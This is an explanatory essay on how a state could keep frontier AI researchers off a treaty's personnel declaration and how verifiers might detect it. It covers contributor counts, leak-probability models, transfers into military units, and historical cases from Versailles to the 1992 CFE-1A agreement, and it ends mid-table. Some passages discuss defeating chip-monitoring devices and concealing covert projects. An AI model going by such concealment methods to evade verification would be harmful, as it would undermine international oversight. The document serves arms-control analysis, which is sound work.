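# How a state could keep frontier AI researchers off a declared personnel list, and what would reveal it

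## What would a declared list of AI personnel contain, and what does keeping someone off it mean?

A personnel declaration is a list that a state submits under an international agreement, identifying the people who work on an activity the agreement covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors, and Scher (2026) cites this as a precedent for AI in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A personnel declaration for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) would extend the practice from activities to people.

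No treaty has settled what an entry would contain. To be of much use, it would probably need a name, an employer, a place of work, a role and dates. A looser version would give only posts and numbers, such as forty research engineers at one site. The verifier (the international body or rival state that checks the list) can cross-check a name, which means matching it against a record made independently of the declaration, such as a payroll, a visa file or a patent application. It can do far less with a headcount. But states have reasons to prefer a headcount. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the location of a person's home or workplace may bear on national security if that person holds an important role.

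Two further rules decide who belongs on the list. A threshold sets the level of time, role, skill or access above which the state must declare someone, and a look-back date sets how far back that duty goes. Anyone the state must declare under these rules is a covered person. The state can legally leave out a researcher who falls below the threshold, so "keeping someone off" means omitting or disguising a covered person.

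If the agreement is a ban, a state can declare people doing permitted work close to what is banned, and people who did the forbidden work before the ban, but it won't declare anyone doing forbidden work now. Scher's example is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could go on serving their existing models. Their staff would keep their skills, and many would keep their jobs. A covered project is any AI development that the agreement limits, monitors or bans. Under a ban, most of the people on an honest list would be people who could work on a banned project but don't.

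### Why list people as well as chips

Most proposals for limiting frontier AI start with computing hardware, because the specialised chips are expensive, physical and made by a handful of firms. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that chip controls would not be enough. AI progress also depends on data and algorithms, which would keep improving under an agreement that limited only computing power, and better algorithms would get more out of the remaining chips.

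A fair amount of algorithmic research needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide. That is more than an ordinary household owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. If the hardware is that easy to hide, tracking the researchers may be a better way to detect the work.

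How much better is open to dispute. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so anyone advancing the frontier eventually has to test at scale, and larger experiments are easier to detect. Harack and colleagues ask whether the effort of monitoring people would be better spent on monitoring machines. They write that it is extremely difficult to account for everyone who might know a given fact, but comparatively easy to account for all cutting-edge AI hardware.

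The case for a list also weakens as AI systems take over AI research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement enters into force. A secret project needs both experts and chips until then, but only chips afterwards, so a list of people becomes less useful to the verifier. The list is therefore worth most if states agree on it early, which is also when they have shown the least interest in any agreement.

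The size of the list also matters. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. The estimates he draws on range from thousands, counting technical staff at the frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. A verifier could work with a register of twenty thousand people, but one of twenty million would be close to a census of a profession and would go out of date faster than anyone could review it.

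### The nearest draft text, and the law as it stands

The closest thing to a treaty clause on listing AI personnel is Article IX of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would cause human extinction. Article IX would have each state create or empower a domestic agency whose tasks include maintaining "awareness of and relationships with" researchers who work near the restricted areas. The stated purpose is to tell those researchers what the restrictions are.

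A division of the ISIA, the treaty's international agency, is responsible for verification. Its methods "could include" interviewing researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work on adjacent ones, monitoring these researchers' employment status and whereabouts, and stationing auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations. The states promise to assist. The findings are reported to the treaty's Executive Council, and the reports are meant to protect private and state secrets as far as possible.

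No clause sets out a roster. Article IX arguably presupposes one, since nobody can monitor the whereabouts of people they have not identified. But it does not specify who identifies them, sets no threshold or look-back date ("previously worked" could mean last year or 2012), and does not require states to submit names. If a state had promised a full list, a missing name would itself be a breach. Under Article IX as drafted, the verifier would have to show that the missing person did forbidden research, or that the state had failed to assist, which is a vaguer charge.

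Whom a list under this treaty would cover depends on the preceding article, *Article VIII*. It restricts improvements to the methods for making frontier models, decentralised training methods and those suited to consumer hardware, research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, and advances in the manufacture and design of AI-relevant chips. The list would therefore include chip designers and process engineers as well as machine-learning researchers. The treaty's technical body could also revise these categories as conditions change, so someone could become covered without changing jobs.

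In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a related draft built around a coalition that the United States and China would lead. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. As of late November 2026, there is still no publicly reported agreement in force that requires a state to list its AI researchers.

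Governments have agreed to much less. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Days before that meeting, a channel for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not operational, VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the same summit, Trump said he opposed any form of global AI regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

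Other governments have called for more but have not secured it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, is a diplomatic statement of shared interest and responsibility. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject that diplomats have discussed for years, ended with two more years for proposals that may end up optional, according to *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (Mother Jones, 2026).

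The White House Accord of 29 September is not legally binding and applies to companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments, none of which is a staff list: internal controls on models, a team to oversee those controls, outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports.

### Three ways for a list to be false

A declaration is correct if everything on it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. A list can be one without the other, and the verifier has to look in different places for false entries and missing ones.

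Harack and colleagues favour agreements built on declarations because they narrow the search for non-compliance. Once a state has committed itself to a version of the facts, a verifier needs only to find a discrepancy with it. This seems right, but a list of people is harder to keep accurate than a list of missiles, because people resign, change their names, go on leave and move between projects. Any list of twenty thousand people will contain honest errors, so a state caught leaving someone out can always claim that the omission was also a mistake.

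Deliberate falsehoods come in three forms, and an invented case of each will show how differently they look from outside.

A state might declare a national laboratory with 400 researchers, and inspectors might visit it and find all 400 entries accurate. But thirty more people who work on the same training runs are paid by an institute across the road and aren't on the list. Because these people are missing from a known project, the verifier at least knows which building to visit and whose colleagues to talk to.

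A second state declares four AI companies and every researcher in them, including interns. It also runs a group of eighty people in a building the verifier doesn't know about. This group is a covert project, meaning a covered project that the state hides entirely. Every entry on the list is accurate, so inspectors could confirm all of them at the four companies without getting any closer to finding the group.

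In a third state, the list includes Dr M. as a maintenance engineer at a data centre. She does work there, but her job is designing new training methods. The list is complete in that it includes her, but it is incorrect because it misstates her role. This is the easiest of the three cases for a verifier, who has a name and a workplace and can ask her what she does. The verifier's task is harder if maintenance engineers fall below the threshold for declaration. The state then need not list Dr M. at all, and her false role is recorded in her employer's personnel file instead of the declaration.

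A cover company is a firm whose stated business hides who employs its staff or what they do. One could be used in any of these cases, to pay the thirty, house the eighty or give Dr M. her job title.

### Who would be doing the hiding

Scher organises his analysis around three kinds of violator, and a personnel list bears on them very unequally.

The first is a covert state project, which he compares to a secret Manhattan Project. It is very good at security and may have secret data centres, and the verifier may not have heard even a rumour of it. The second is an established organisation that everyone knows about, very good at AI development and generally law-abiding. His examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, which trains models in a decentralised way. The third is a rogue academic or poorly funded researcher, who may act from ideology and would probably make slow progress, if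 any, through many small contributions or a new paradigm.

Declaration suits established organisations. Scher expects that an agreement would require organisations and individuals who pose a significant risk of doing restricted research to declare themselves to the verifier and accept monitoring. Much of the monitoring he has in mind, such as supervised software on work computers or compliance statements signed by several employees, depends on first establishing who the employees are. For established organisations, a personnel list is mostly an administrative tool, and a false one would probably leave people out or misstate their roles.

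A rogue researcher is unlikely to come forward, but a state has little reason to protect him and may well help look for him. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

A covert state project is the hard case because the state that compiles the list wants it to be wrong. Scher therefore puts declared organisations and covert projects under separate headings. For covert projects he relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, neither of which depends on what the state declares. A declaration can still help indirectly by giving the verifier a list of people who should be working where the state says they are.

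### Proving that nobody is missing

An honest state can produce each of its declared researchers, their contracts and their work, but it cannot easily show that there is nobody else. Harack and colleagues describe the aim of personnel controls as showing that a state's people are managed as the agreement requires "and that no additional personnel are present". They regard the second half as the difficult part. A state can give a highly credible account of what a given team does, but it can hardly demonstrate that no team anywhere is doing a particular kind of work.

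Checking the researchers on a declared list, however many and however thoroughly, cannot prove that the list is complete, though finding one undeclared researcher at work would disprove it. Honest states therefore face this problem too, and one that is falsely accused has no document that would clear it.

Harack and colleagues note that even if AI systems continuously monitored all key personnel, the state would still have to prove that no one else could break the agreement. The monitoring system would also be an extremely valuable target for spies. Their report deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including high secrecy and rapid algorithmic progress, so it may be too pessimistic about low-stakes agreements. States have sometimes accepted less than certainty in the past. The report quotes George Shultz, then the American secretary of state, who testified in 1988 about a treaty on intermediate-range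 missiles. He said that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that his government judged the treaty's layers of procedure to be enough for effective verification.

Verifiers can partly get around the problem when the thing they are counting is finite. If they know roughly how many AI chips exist, each chip they account for shrinks the largest secret project that the rest could support. The same subtraction works for people, but less well, because the total is harder to estimate. Chips come from a few factories that keep production records, while researchers come from universities, neighbouring fields and other countries, and some teach themselves. If a country has 20,000 people with the relevant skills and the verifier has satisfied itself about 19,600 of them, at most 400 could be working in secret. But the 20,000 is an estimate, and if the true figure is 25,000,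 the unexplained remainder is 5,400. Even a remainder of 400 is reassuring only if a secret project would need more people than that.

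## How many people would a secret frontier AI project need to hide?

A state with 400 researchers whose work is unaccounted for could staff a secret frontier project if the work takes 200 people, but not if it takes 2,000. Most public evidence on how many people are needed comes from the contributor lists that companies attach to papers about their models.

### Team sizes on the public record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct names in the contributions sections of papers on three models. Scher and colleagues made a similar count for six models in the notes to their draft agreement. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, so the figures may not match what a team would need today.

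| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | – | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google DeepMind) | – | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | – | 559 | Scher and colleagues |
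| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | – | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | – | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | – | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

These numbers are rougher than they look. Companies don't agree on what makes someone a contributor, and the two groups of researchers got different totals for Llama 3. The lists also don't show how much work each person did, so someone who helped for two weeks may count the same as someone who stayed for two years.

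The counts also omit many people. The GPT-4 paper thanks Microsoft's Azure cloud business for infrastructure but does not seem to name its staff. Baker and colleagues add that the lists probably exclude people who build and maintain data centres, employees of suppliers, and some of the developers' own staff, such as those who work on products. A secret project with no public product could do without product staff, but it would still need electricians and others to build and maintain its data centres.

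The low figures matter most to a verifier, who needs to know how small a competent project could be. All three Chinese teams in the table have fewer than 200 names. If 200 people are enough, a state with 400 unexplained researchers could staff two such projects.

This comparison could underestimate or overestimate how many people a hidden team would need. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI could recruit openly and read what their competitors published, and under a ban there would be much less new work to read, so a hidden team might need more people. But a team that starts now can also begin from models and methods that those three companies didn't have, which might reduce the number it needs.

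Some forbidden work would need far fewer people than any team in the table. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and AI chips. They are less confident that it would notice a search for an alternative to today's machine learning, which might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

### Who else would know

People whom the state would not have to declare could also expose the project. An electrician who wires a secret data centre, for example, would probably fall below any threshold for declaration, but she could still tell somebody about the building.

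Baker and colleagues list which employees would have information about each kind of violation. If a state secretly runs forbidden work in a data centre that the verifier already knows about, the AI researchers and engineers would know, as would the officials who ordered the work, the staff who manage the computing cluster, and anyone whose job is to fool the monitoring equipment. If the state builds a hidden data centre instead, construction workers, guards, maintenance staff, chip and energy suppliers, and the people who handle the money, purchasing and legal work may also have information.

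So a secret team inside a known facility has fewer people to keep quiet than one in a new building. In the invented cases above, each of the thirty undeclared people who share a declared laboratory's training runs should be easier to conceal than each of the eighty in an undisclosed building.

Many of these people wouldn't realise what they knew. A guard, for example, might believe he was protecting a bank's servers. Baker and colleagues point out that such an employee may still know something that contradicts the state's declaration, and an interviewer could bring it out by asking him to compare what he knows with the declaration. The state can reduce this risk by telling each person as little as possible, though that also hinders the research.

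Inspections would increase the number of accomplices a state needs. If AI chips had features that recorded their use, or if the verifier attached monitoring devices to them, the state would need people who could defeat these measures. They would probably be specialists in hardware security, who are scarce. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed put the number in the United States at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and said that maybe a handful of groups do very good offensive work and that they know each other. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200 serious researchers in the field. A verifier could plausibly get to know most of the leading specialists, which would not be feasible with machine-learning researchers.

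Tampering with a chip's design before manufacture would involve even more people. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would know of such a change by default, because it needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. This advantage for verifiers is mostly hypothetical for now, because a state needs no specialists to defeat monitoring devices that have not been installed. Baker and colleagues stress that many of the monitoring technologies they describe do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

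### How many people could lead the work

Contributor lists count everyone who helped, but a project also needs people who know how to run it. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), Heath asked David Luan how many people in the world could conceive and train a frontier model. Luan led Amazon's artificial general intelligence research laboratory at the time and had earlier led research and engineering teams at OpenAI. He said he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a very large computing budget. He thought perhaps another 500 would be extremely valuable if enough of the 150 were there to guide them, and agreed that the total was probably below 1,000.

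Programmers writing an ordinary application can divide it into parts and work on them separately. But in training a model, Luan said, every decision interferes with every other, because the only product is one set of numbers. So he would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones. If he's right, a secret project could need far fewer people than the 1,254 named on the Gemini list.

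Luan gave his figure offhand in an interview, and it has perhaps been relied on more than it should be. Scher and colleagues cite it when they suggest that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, and a footnote to *Article IX* quotes it too, so two draft treaties rely on the same remark. Luan was also explaining why AI companies were right to pay researchers so much, which gave him a reason to stress how few there were.

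The 150 people are a worldwide total, spread over rival companies and several countries, and no single project would have them all. People at that level tend to be well known in their field, so if a state moved twenty of them into a secret project, their absence would be conspicuous and the state would have to explain it.

A patient state might avoid hiring well-known researchers. Luan said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance make a large difference very quickly. They need only a few experienced colleagues. A verifier who closely watched the 150 people on the list could miss those who would be on it in 2030.

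Beyond this small group, the number of people depends on how much skill the verifier thinks a project requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The six contributor counts in their notes total 2,708, and they round up because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their contributors to be counted. They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million, though only a few thousand of those employees may be crucial.

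A hidden team of 200 would be one in 25 of the first 5,000, but only one in 350 of the conference-goers. A verifier might notice 200 people missing from the smaller group by asking around. To notice them missing from the larger group, it would need a good register, and people often stop attending conferences or change fields.

A ban would reduce the number of willing recruits. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. For the 5,000 people at the top companies, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. A team of 50 would be smaller than any in the table above, while 500 people would be enough to staff the DeepSeek-V3 project twice if they all worked in the same place.

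This conversion from effort to people is crude, because Scher's guess also covers investment. The estimate is probably a poor guide to a covert state project, because most of the reduction comes from fear of prison, social stigma and the loss of funding. A government that orders the work can offer its researchers immunity, honour and a salary.

### The chance that somebody talks

Every extra person who knows about a project is another person who might expose it, through conscience, a grudge, carelessness or money. A simple model shows how the risk grows. Suppose that each person has the same probability *p* of exposing the project in any one year. The probability that one person keeps the secret for a year is then 1 − *p*. If *N* people must all keep it for *t* years, and nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's, the probability of at least one leak is

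1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

If *p* = 0.0005, a purely illustrative value, one person in 2,000 talks each year. Over three years, a project of 150 people would then have about a 20 per cent chance of leaking, and one of 1,500 about 89 per cent. On these numbers, a verifier could reasonably expect to hear about the large project but would probably miss the small one.

In the formula, only the product of people and years matters, so 150 people working for three years run the same risk of exposure as 450 working for one. A state that plans a shorter project can therefore use a larger team at the same risk.

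The results depend heavily on *p*, and the best-known attempt to measure it is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need the silence of too many people to last. He took his leak rates from three American scandals:

- the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, with 30,000 people and six years until Edward Snowden exposed it
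- the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, with 6,700 people and 25 years
- misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, with 500 people and six years.

For each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out, then calculated the value of *p* that would produce this. The value for PRISM was 0.00000409, or about four people in a million each year. The value for Tuskegee was nearly the same. For the FBI case it was 0.000245, about 60 times the PRISM value.

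With these values, the formula above gives the following chances of a leak within three years. The column for 470 people corresponds to the GPT-5 list.

| Yearly leak probability per person | 50 people | 150 people | 470 people | 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (illustrative) | 7% | 20% | 51% | 89% |
| 0.000245 (FBI case) | 4% | 10% | 29% | 67% |
| 0.00000409 (PRISM case) | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

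At the lowest value, a verifier who waited for a leak would almost certainly never see one, even if the project employed 1,500 people. This seems to conflict with the paper's stated conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. Grimes's argument works well against the popular conspiracy theories he tested, most of which would need hundreds of thousands of participants. But his own figures show a much lower risk of exposure for smaller groups. He calculates that 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. Every team in the table of contributors except Google's is well below that size.

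Unlike the simpler formula above, his caps expected exposures at one per year, however many people are involved, so a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The difference is negligible for 150 people, but for 1,500 people at the FBI rate, his formula gives 60 per cent and the simpler one gives 67.

The 2016 paper has a second problem when the group shrinks. As conspirators die, its curves for the chance that the secret has come out rise and then fall, although a secret that is out can't become secret again. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time. For a group of constant size, the two papers use the same formula, so the figures here don't change. The 2021 paper also takes its leak rate from the 2016 paper, so it doesn't provide a second measurement.

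### Why the leak rate is so uncertain

Much of the spread in *p* comes from not knowing how many people knew each secret. For PRISM, Grimes used the whole staff of the National Security Agency, though he says far fewer probably knew. If the true number was 300, his calculation gives a *p* of about 0.0004, which is a hundred times higher and close to the illustrative value. For Tuskegee, he used the present-day officer corps of the entire Public Health Service, although the study chiefly concerned its much smaller venereal disease division. He chose these large figures deliberately, to make conspiracies look as durable as he could.

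There is also an error in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. Secrets that were kept can't enter the sample, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to reveal secrets than they are. Grimes accepts that this may bias his estimate but thinks his generous staff numbers more than make up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without a list of the secrets that were kept.

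The cases also come from one country, where an insider could go to a newspaper. A state that vets its researchers, watches their families and controls where they travel could have a much lower *p*. Baker and colleagues raise a similar worry about a violator that uses only a small, closely watched group. A verifier may be able to raise *p* with protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, but the three cases don't show by how much.

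Speaking up doesn't always expose a secret. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who revealed the FBI laboratory's failings, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, years before Peter Buxtun's disclosures in 1972. In the formula, the first leak ends the secret, but in practice somebody has to hear it, believe it and be able to act on it.

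The assumption that leaks are independent is at least as doubtful. People on a secret project share a manager, a security office and a cause, so whatever tempts one of them to talk is likely to tempt others. Suppose that half of all secret projects have such good security that nobody ever leaks, while in the other half *p* is 0.001. The average is still 0.0005, but the chance of a leak from a randomly chosen project of 1,500 people falls from 89 per cent to 49, because all the leaks come from the less secure half. For 150 people it falls only from 20 per cent to 18. The simple formula therefore overstates the verifier's chances most for large teams, where it also predicts the highest chance of a leak.

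A leak can also set off other leaks or prompt a crackdown. Grimes argues that a conspiracy that got rid of its own members would probably spread panic and make each survivor more likely to talk. A milder form of this could happen in a laboratory that suddenly dismisses staff or confiscates their passports. The risk of leaks in such a project would come in bursts, so a steady yearly rate would describe it poorly.

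For a verifier, the uncertainty about *p* is worse than the uncertainty about team size. Plausible teams run from about 150 people to 1,500, a factor of ten, while Grimes's estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 60 even before allowing for a more repressive state. At the PRISM rate, about 4,200 people could work for three years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure. At the FBI rate, only about 70 could. Better counts of contributors won't settle which rate is closer to the truth. Knowing how many people were in on past secret weapons programmes, and for how long, would help more, provided the record includes those that stayed hidden until their governments chose to reveal them.

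### If AI systems do the research

All these counts assume that people do the work. Scher reports that frontier AI companies are trying to automate their own engineering and research, and that humans remain important in the process but the balance is likely to shift substantially toward automation within several years. In the extreme case, a secret project would need computing power but hardly any researchers.

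Under the leak model, if automation cut a team from 150 people to 50, the chance of a leak over three years would fall from 20 per cent to 7 per cent at the illustrative rate. If automation also shortened the work to one year, the chance would be about 2.5 per cent. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially when the models are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

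Outsiders can't easily tell how far automation has reduced the number of people a project needs. A company may say that AI systems write most of its code, but its engineers may still choose the experiments, check the results and repair what breaks. They may also use the time saved to attempt more, so that the company gets more done with the same number of employees. To estimate the size of a hidden team, a verifier would need to know how few people could keep the work going at an acceptable speed. A company that isn't hiding its staff has little reason to find out, because it gains little by being small.

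Computing power may limit how much a state gains by replacing researchers with AI systems, since those systems would still have to test their ideas at scale. Scher says it is not publicly established how much a lack of computing power holds back frontier research. If it is the main constraint, a state that automates its research might need more chips and so become easier to detect by other means.

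Baker and colleagues reply that a project would still need some people even if AI systems could replace every AI engineer. Somebody would have to lead the organisation, build and maintain the data centres and, perhaps, oversee the systems once they are in use. They also suggest requiring automated engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour, but those people would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

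This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody would be left to talk, but it is a weaker reason to rely on a personnel list. The leaders of a covert project would be among the people most committed to it. The technicians might talk more readily, but a technician who replaces failed parts in a large data centre may not know whether the machines are serving an existing model or training a forbidden one. Neither group consists of AI researchers, so unless the agreement covers data-centre staff and the officials above them, a state could truthfully declare all its AI researchers while ten officials and forty technicians ran a secret project.

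## Could researchers be moved into military units or intelligence agencies?

Most states already employ people whose names they keep secret. Armies and intelligence agencies have their own payrolls and guarded buildings, and their staff can be prosecuted for talking about their work. A state that wanted to keep fifty or two hundred researchers off a personnel declaration could transfer them to one of these organizations without creating anything new.

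Whether the transfer would break the agreement depends on the agreement's wording. States are reluctant to open their armed forces to outsiders, so an agreement on AI would probably contain a national-security exemption for certain people, sites or activities. Domestic law already has such exemptions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

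If the agreement exempts everyone who works for a defence ministry, a state could move 60 researchers from a declared laboratory of 400 to an army signals unit and submit a new list of 340 names. The list would be accurate and complete under the agreement's terms. If the agreement exempts only certain work, such as maintaining weapons already in service, the state would be in breach as soon as the 60 went back to training frontier models. But to establish that, the verifier would have to find out what work people in the signals unit do.

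Harack and colleagues suggest a narrower kind of exemption for the early years of an agreement. A state could ask to shield a small number of AI workloads or sites from some kinds of scrutiny, and the parties could tighten the limit over time. They point out that other states could learn from the number and size of these requests, for example about how much of a country's computing power goes to its military. The same would be true of exemptions for people. If a state claimed 50 exempt researchers one year and 400 the next, other states would know that something had changed, but they wouldn't know what it was.

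The records a researcher leaves depend on how she moves. On secondment, her company lends her to a government body and usually keeps employing her, so she still appears in its tax and pension records. A commission makes her a military officer, either full-time or in the reserve. Or she might resign from the company and join an intelligence agency as a civilian. If she becomes a full-time officer or a civilian employee, the government may pay her from a classified budget and have her work on a base, and the records a verifier could use for a cross-check end on the day she leaves the company.

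### Germany's general staff after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on Germany after the First World War, limited people as well as weapons. *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, the U.S. State Department's annotated text, gives a maximum of 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, of whom no more than 300 could work in the war ministries. The treaty also dissolved the Great General Staff, the officers who had planned Germany's wars, and forbade Germany to rebuild it in any form.

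The drafters foresaw that Germany might give soldiers civilian jobs. They required the army's civilian administration to shrink to a tenth of its 1913 size. Germany could employ no more customs officers, forest guards and coastguards than it had in 1913, and its local police could grow only as fast as the population. None of these officials could assemble for military training. A later part of the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training*, barred universities and private societies from any connection with the military authorities.

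After the Treaty of Versailles banned its general staff, Germany kept one under the name Truppenamt, or "troop office". Its officers rewrote German tactics and strategy until the general staff returned under its own name in 1935. Other officers became civilian officials. Some, for instance, worked at a new national archive in Potsdam, which took in the old staff's historical section.

The Allies soon discovered the deception. Their control commission had inspectors inside Germany, and in January 1925 the Allies cited the revival of the general staff in another form as one reason for refusing to leave the occupied zone around Cologne on schedule. The evidence included a German decree of August 1920, which the U.S. State Department notes gave the head of the army directorate the powers of a commander in chief and had to be revoked.

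Counting people by category caused more trouble. In December 1926 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that oversaw the treaty, set the German police at 140,000, down from an earlier figure of 150,000. At the same time it moved 15,000 forest guards and night watchmen from the police to another category of official. Some of the apparent reduction of 10,000 policemen may have come from this relabelling.

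The limit of 100,000 men also left open how many of them could be leaders. An army made up mostly of experienced officers and sergeants can expand quickly by adding recruits. In March 1926 the Conference therefore capped superior officers at 20 per cent of all officers (800 under the treaty's numbers) and non-commissioned officers at 25 per cent of the enlisted men (24,000). A declaration that gave only the number of AI posts would have a similar weakness, since fifty posts could be filled by fifty technicians or by fifty people able to lead a training run.

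The Allies agreed in 1926 to withdraw their military control in Germany. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the American arms control agency, includes a summary of German violations that covers the general staff, military personnel and paramilitary groups. In March 1931 the Conference was still dissatisfied with the results on army and police numbers. In 1935 Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions. The Council of the League of Nations condemned this, and Germany rejected the condemnation.

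By then the Allies had known about the disguised staff for about ten years, so the failure was mostly one of enforcement. Detection may still be harder under an AI agreement. Germany had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, whereas a major power that signed voluntarily would probably give the verifier much less access to its defence ministry.

### Los Alamos, 1943–45

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, part of the Manhattan Project, designed the first atomic bombs. Everyone there shared one postal address, P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe. Security officers gave well-known physicists assumed names, so Enrico Fermi became Henry Farmer and Niels Bohr became Nicholas Baker. Harack and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as an example of a programme that restricted its people's location, travel and contacts.

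General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, meant to commission the scientists at Los Alamos as army officers, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was willing. But the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military discipline would get in the way of research. The scientists stayed civilians, and the University of California ran the laboratory under contract. The army did send technically trained soldiers, in a unit called the Special Engineer Detachment. Someone searching only military personnel records would therefore have found many of the technicians but few of the leading physicists.

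The American public learned of the laboratory in August 1945, but the Soviet Union already knew about it. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who worked there, had passed information to Soviet intelligence. These leaks didn't expose the laboratory to the public, because the Soviet government had its own reasons to keep quiet.

A rival state with spies inside a military AI unit could likewise learn of a violation and hesitate to announce it, because the announcement might expose the spies. An international inspectorate would probably have no spies of its own and would depend on states that had them. Nuclear inspectors already depend on states in this way. Baker and colleagues write that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

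Conditions at Los Alamos also favoured secrecy. Its scientists were working during a world war, and many of them feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Researchers who had to break a peacetime agreement might be less willing to accept censored letters and a false name.

### The Soviet closed institutes

The Soviet Union hid entire towns. It removed the nuclear weapons centre at Sarov from public maps and gave it the postal name Arzamas-16, after a town some distance away. Outsiders knew many defence institutes only by a post-box number, and their staff would say they worked at a "post box".

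Western governments learned about some of these places from German specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken east after 1945. British and American intelligence officers interviewed the specialists when they came home in the 1950s. The specialists' information was often out of date, because the Soviet authorities had kept many of them away from secret work for a year or more before letting them leave. Later, satellite photographs showed fences, laboratories and blocks of flats. Analysts could estimate a town's size from these, but not how many of its residents were physicists rather than teachers or cooks.

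Official statistics gave a national total of scientific workers, but outsiders couldn't be sure how much of the secret sector it covered. The same uncertainty would be a serious problem for a verifier who hoped to estimate the number of hidden researchers by subtracting the declared ones from a national total. An AI team would also be much harder to spot in photographs than a closed town, because two hundred people can work in an ordinary office building on an existing base and live where they lived before.

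### Who counted as a soldier in 1992

In July 1992, 29 states agreed to limit the number of troops they kept in Europe. Their agreement, the *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces* (OSCE, 1992), is usually called CFE-1A because it followed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited weapons. CFE-1A set a ceiling for each country, such as 345,000 for Germany and 1,450,000 for Russia, and had to define who counted towards it.

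| Group | Counts towards the ceiling? | What the state had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time land, air and air defence personnel | Yes | Total, with numbers and locations for most larger units |
| Reservists on full-time duty for more than 90 days in a row | Yes | Total |
| Reservists called up for less time | No | Included in the total of all reservists called up |
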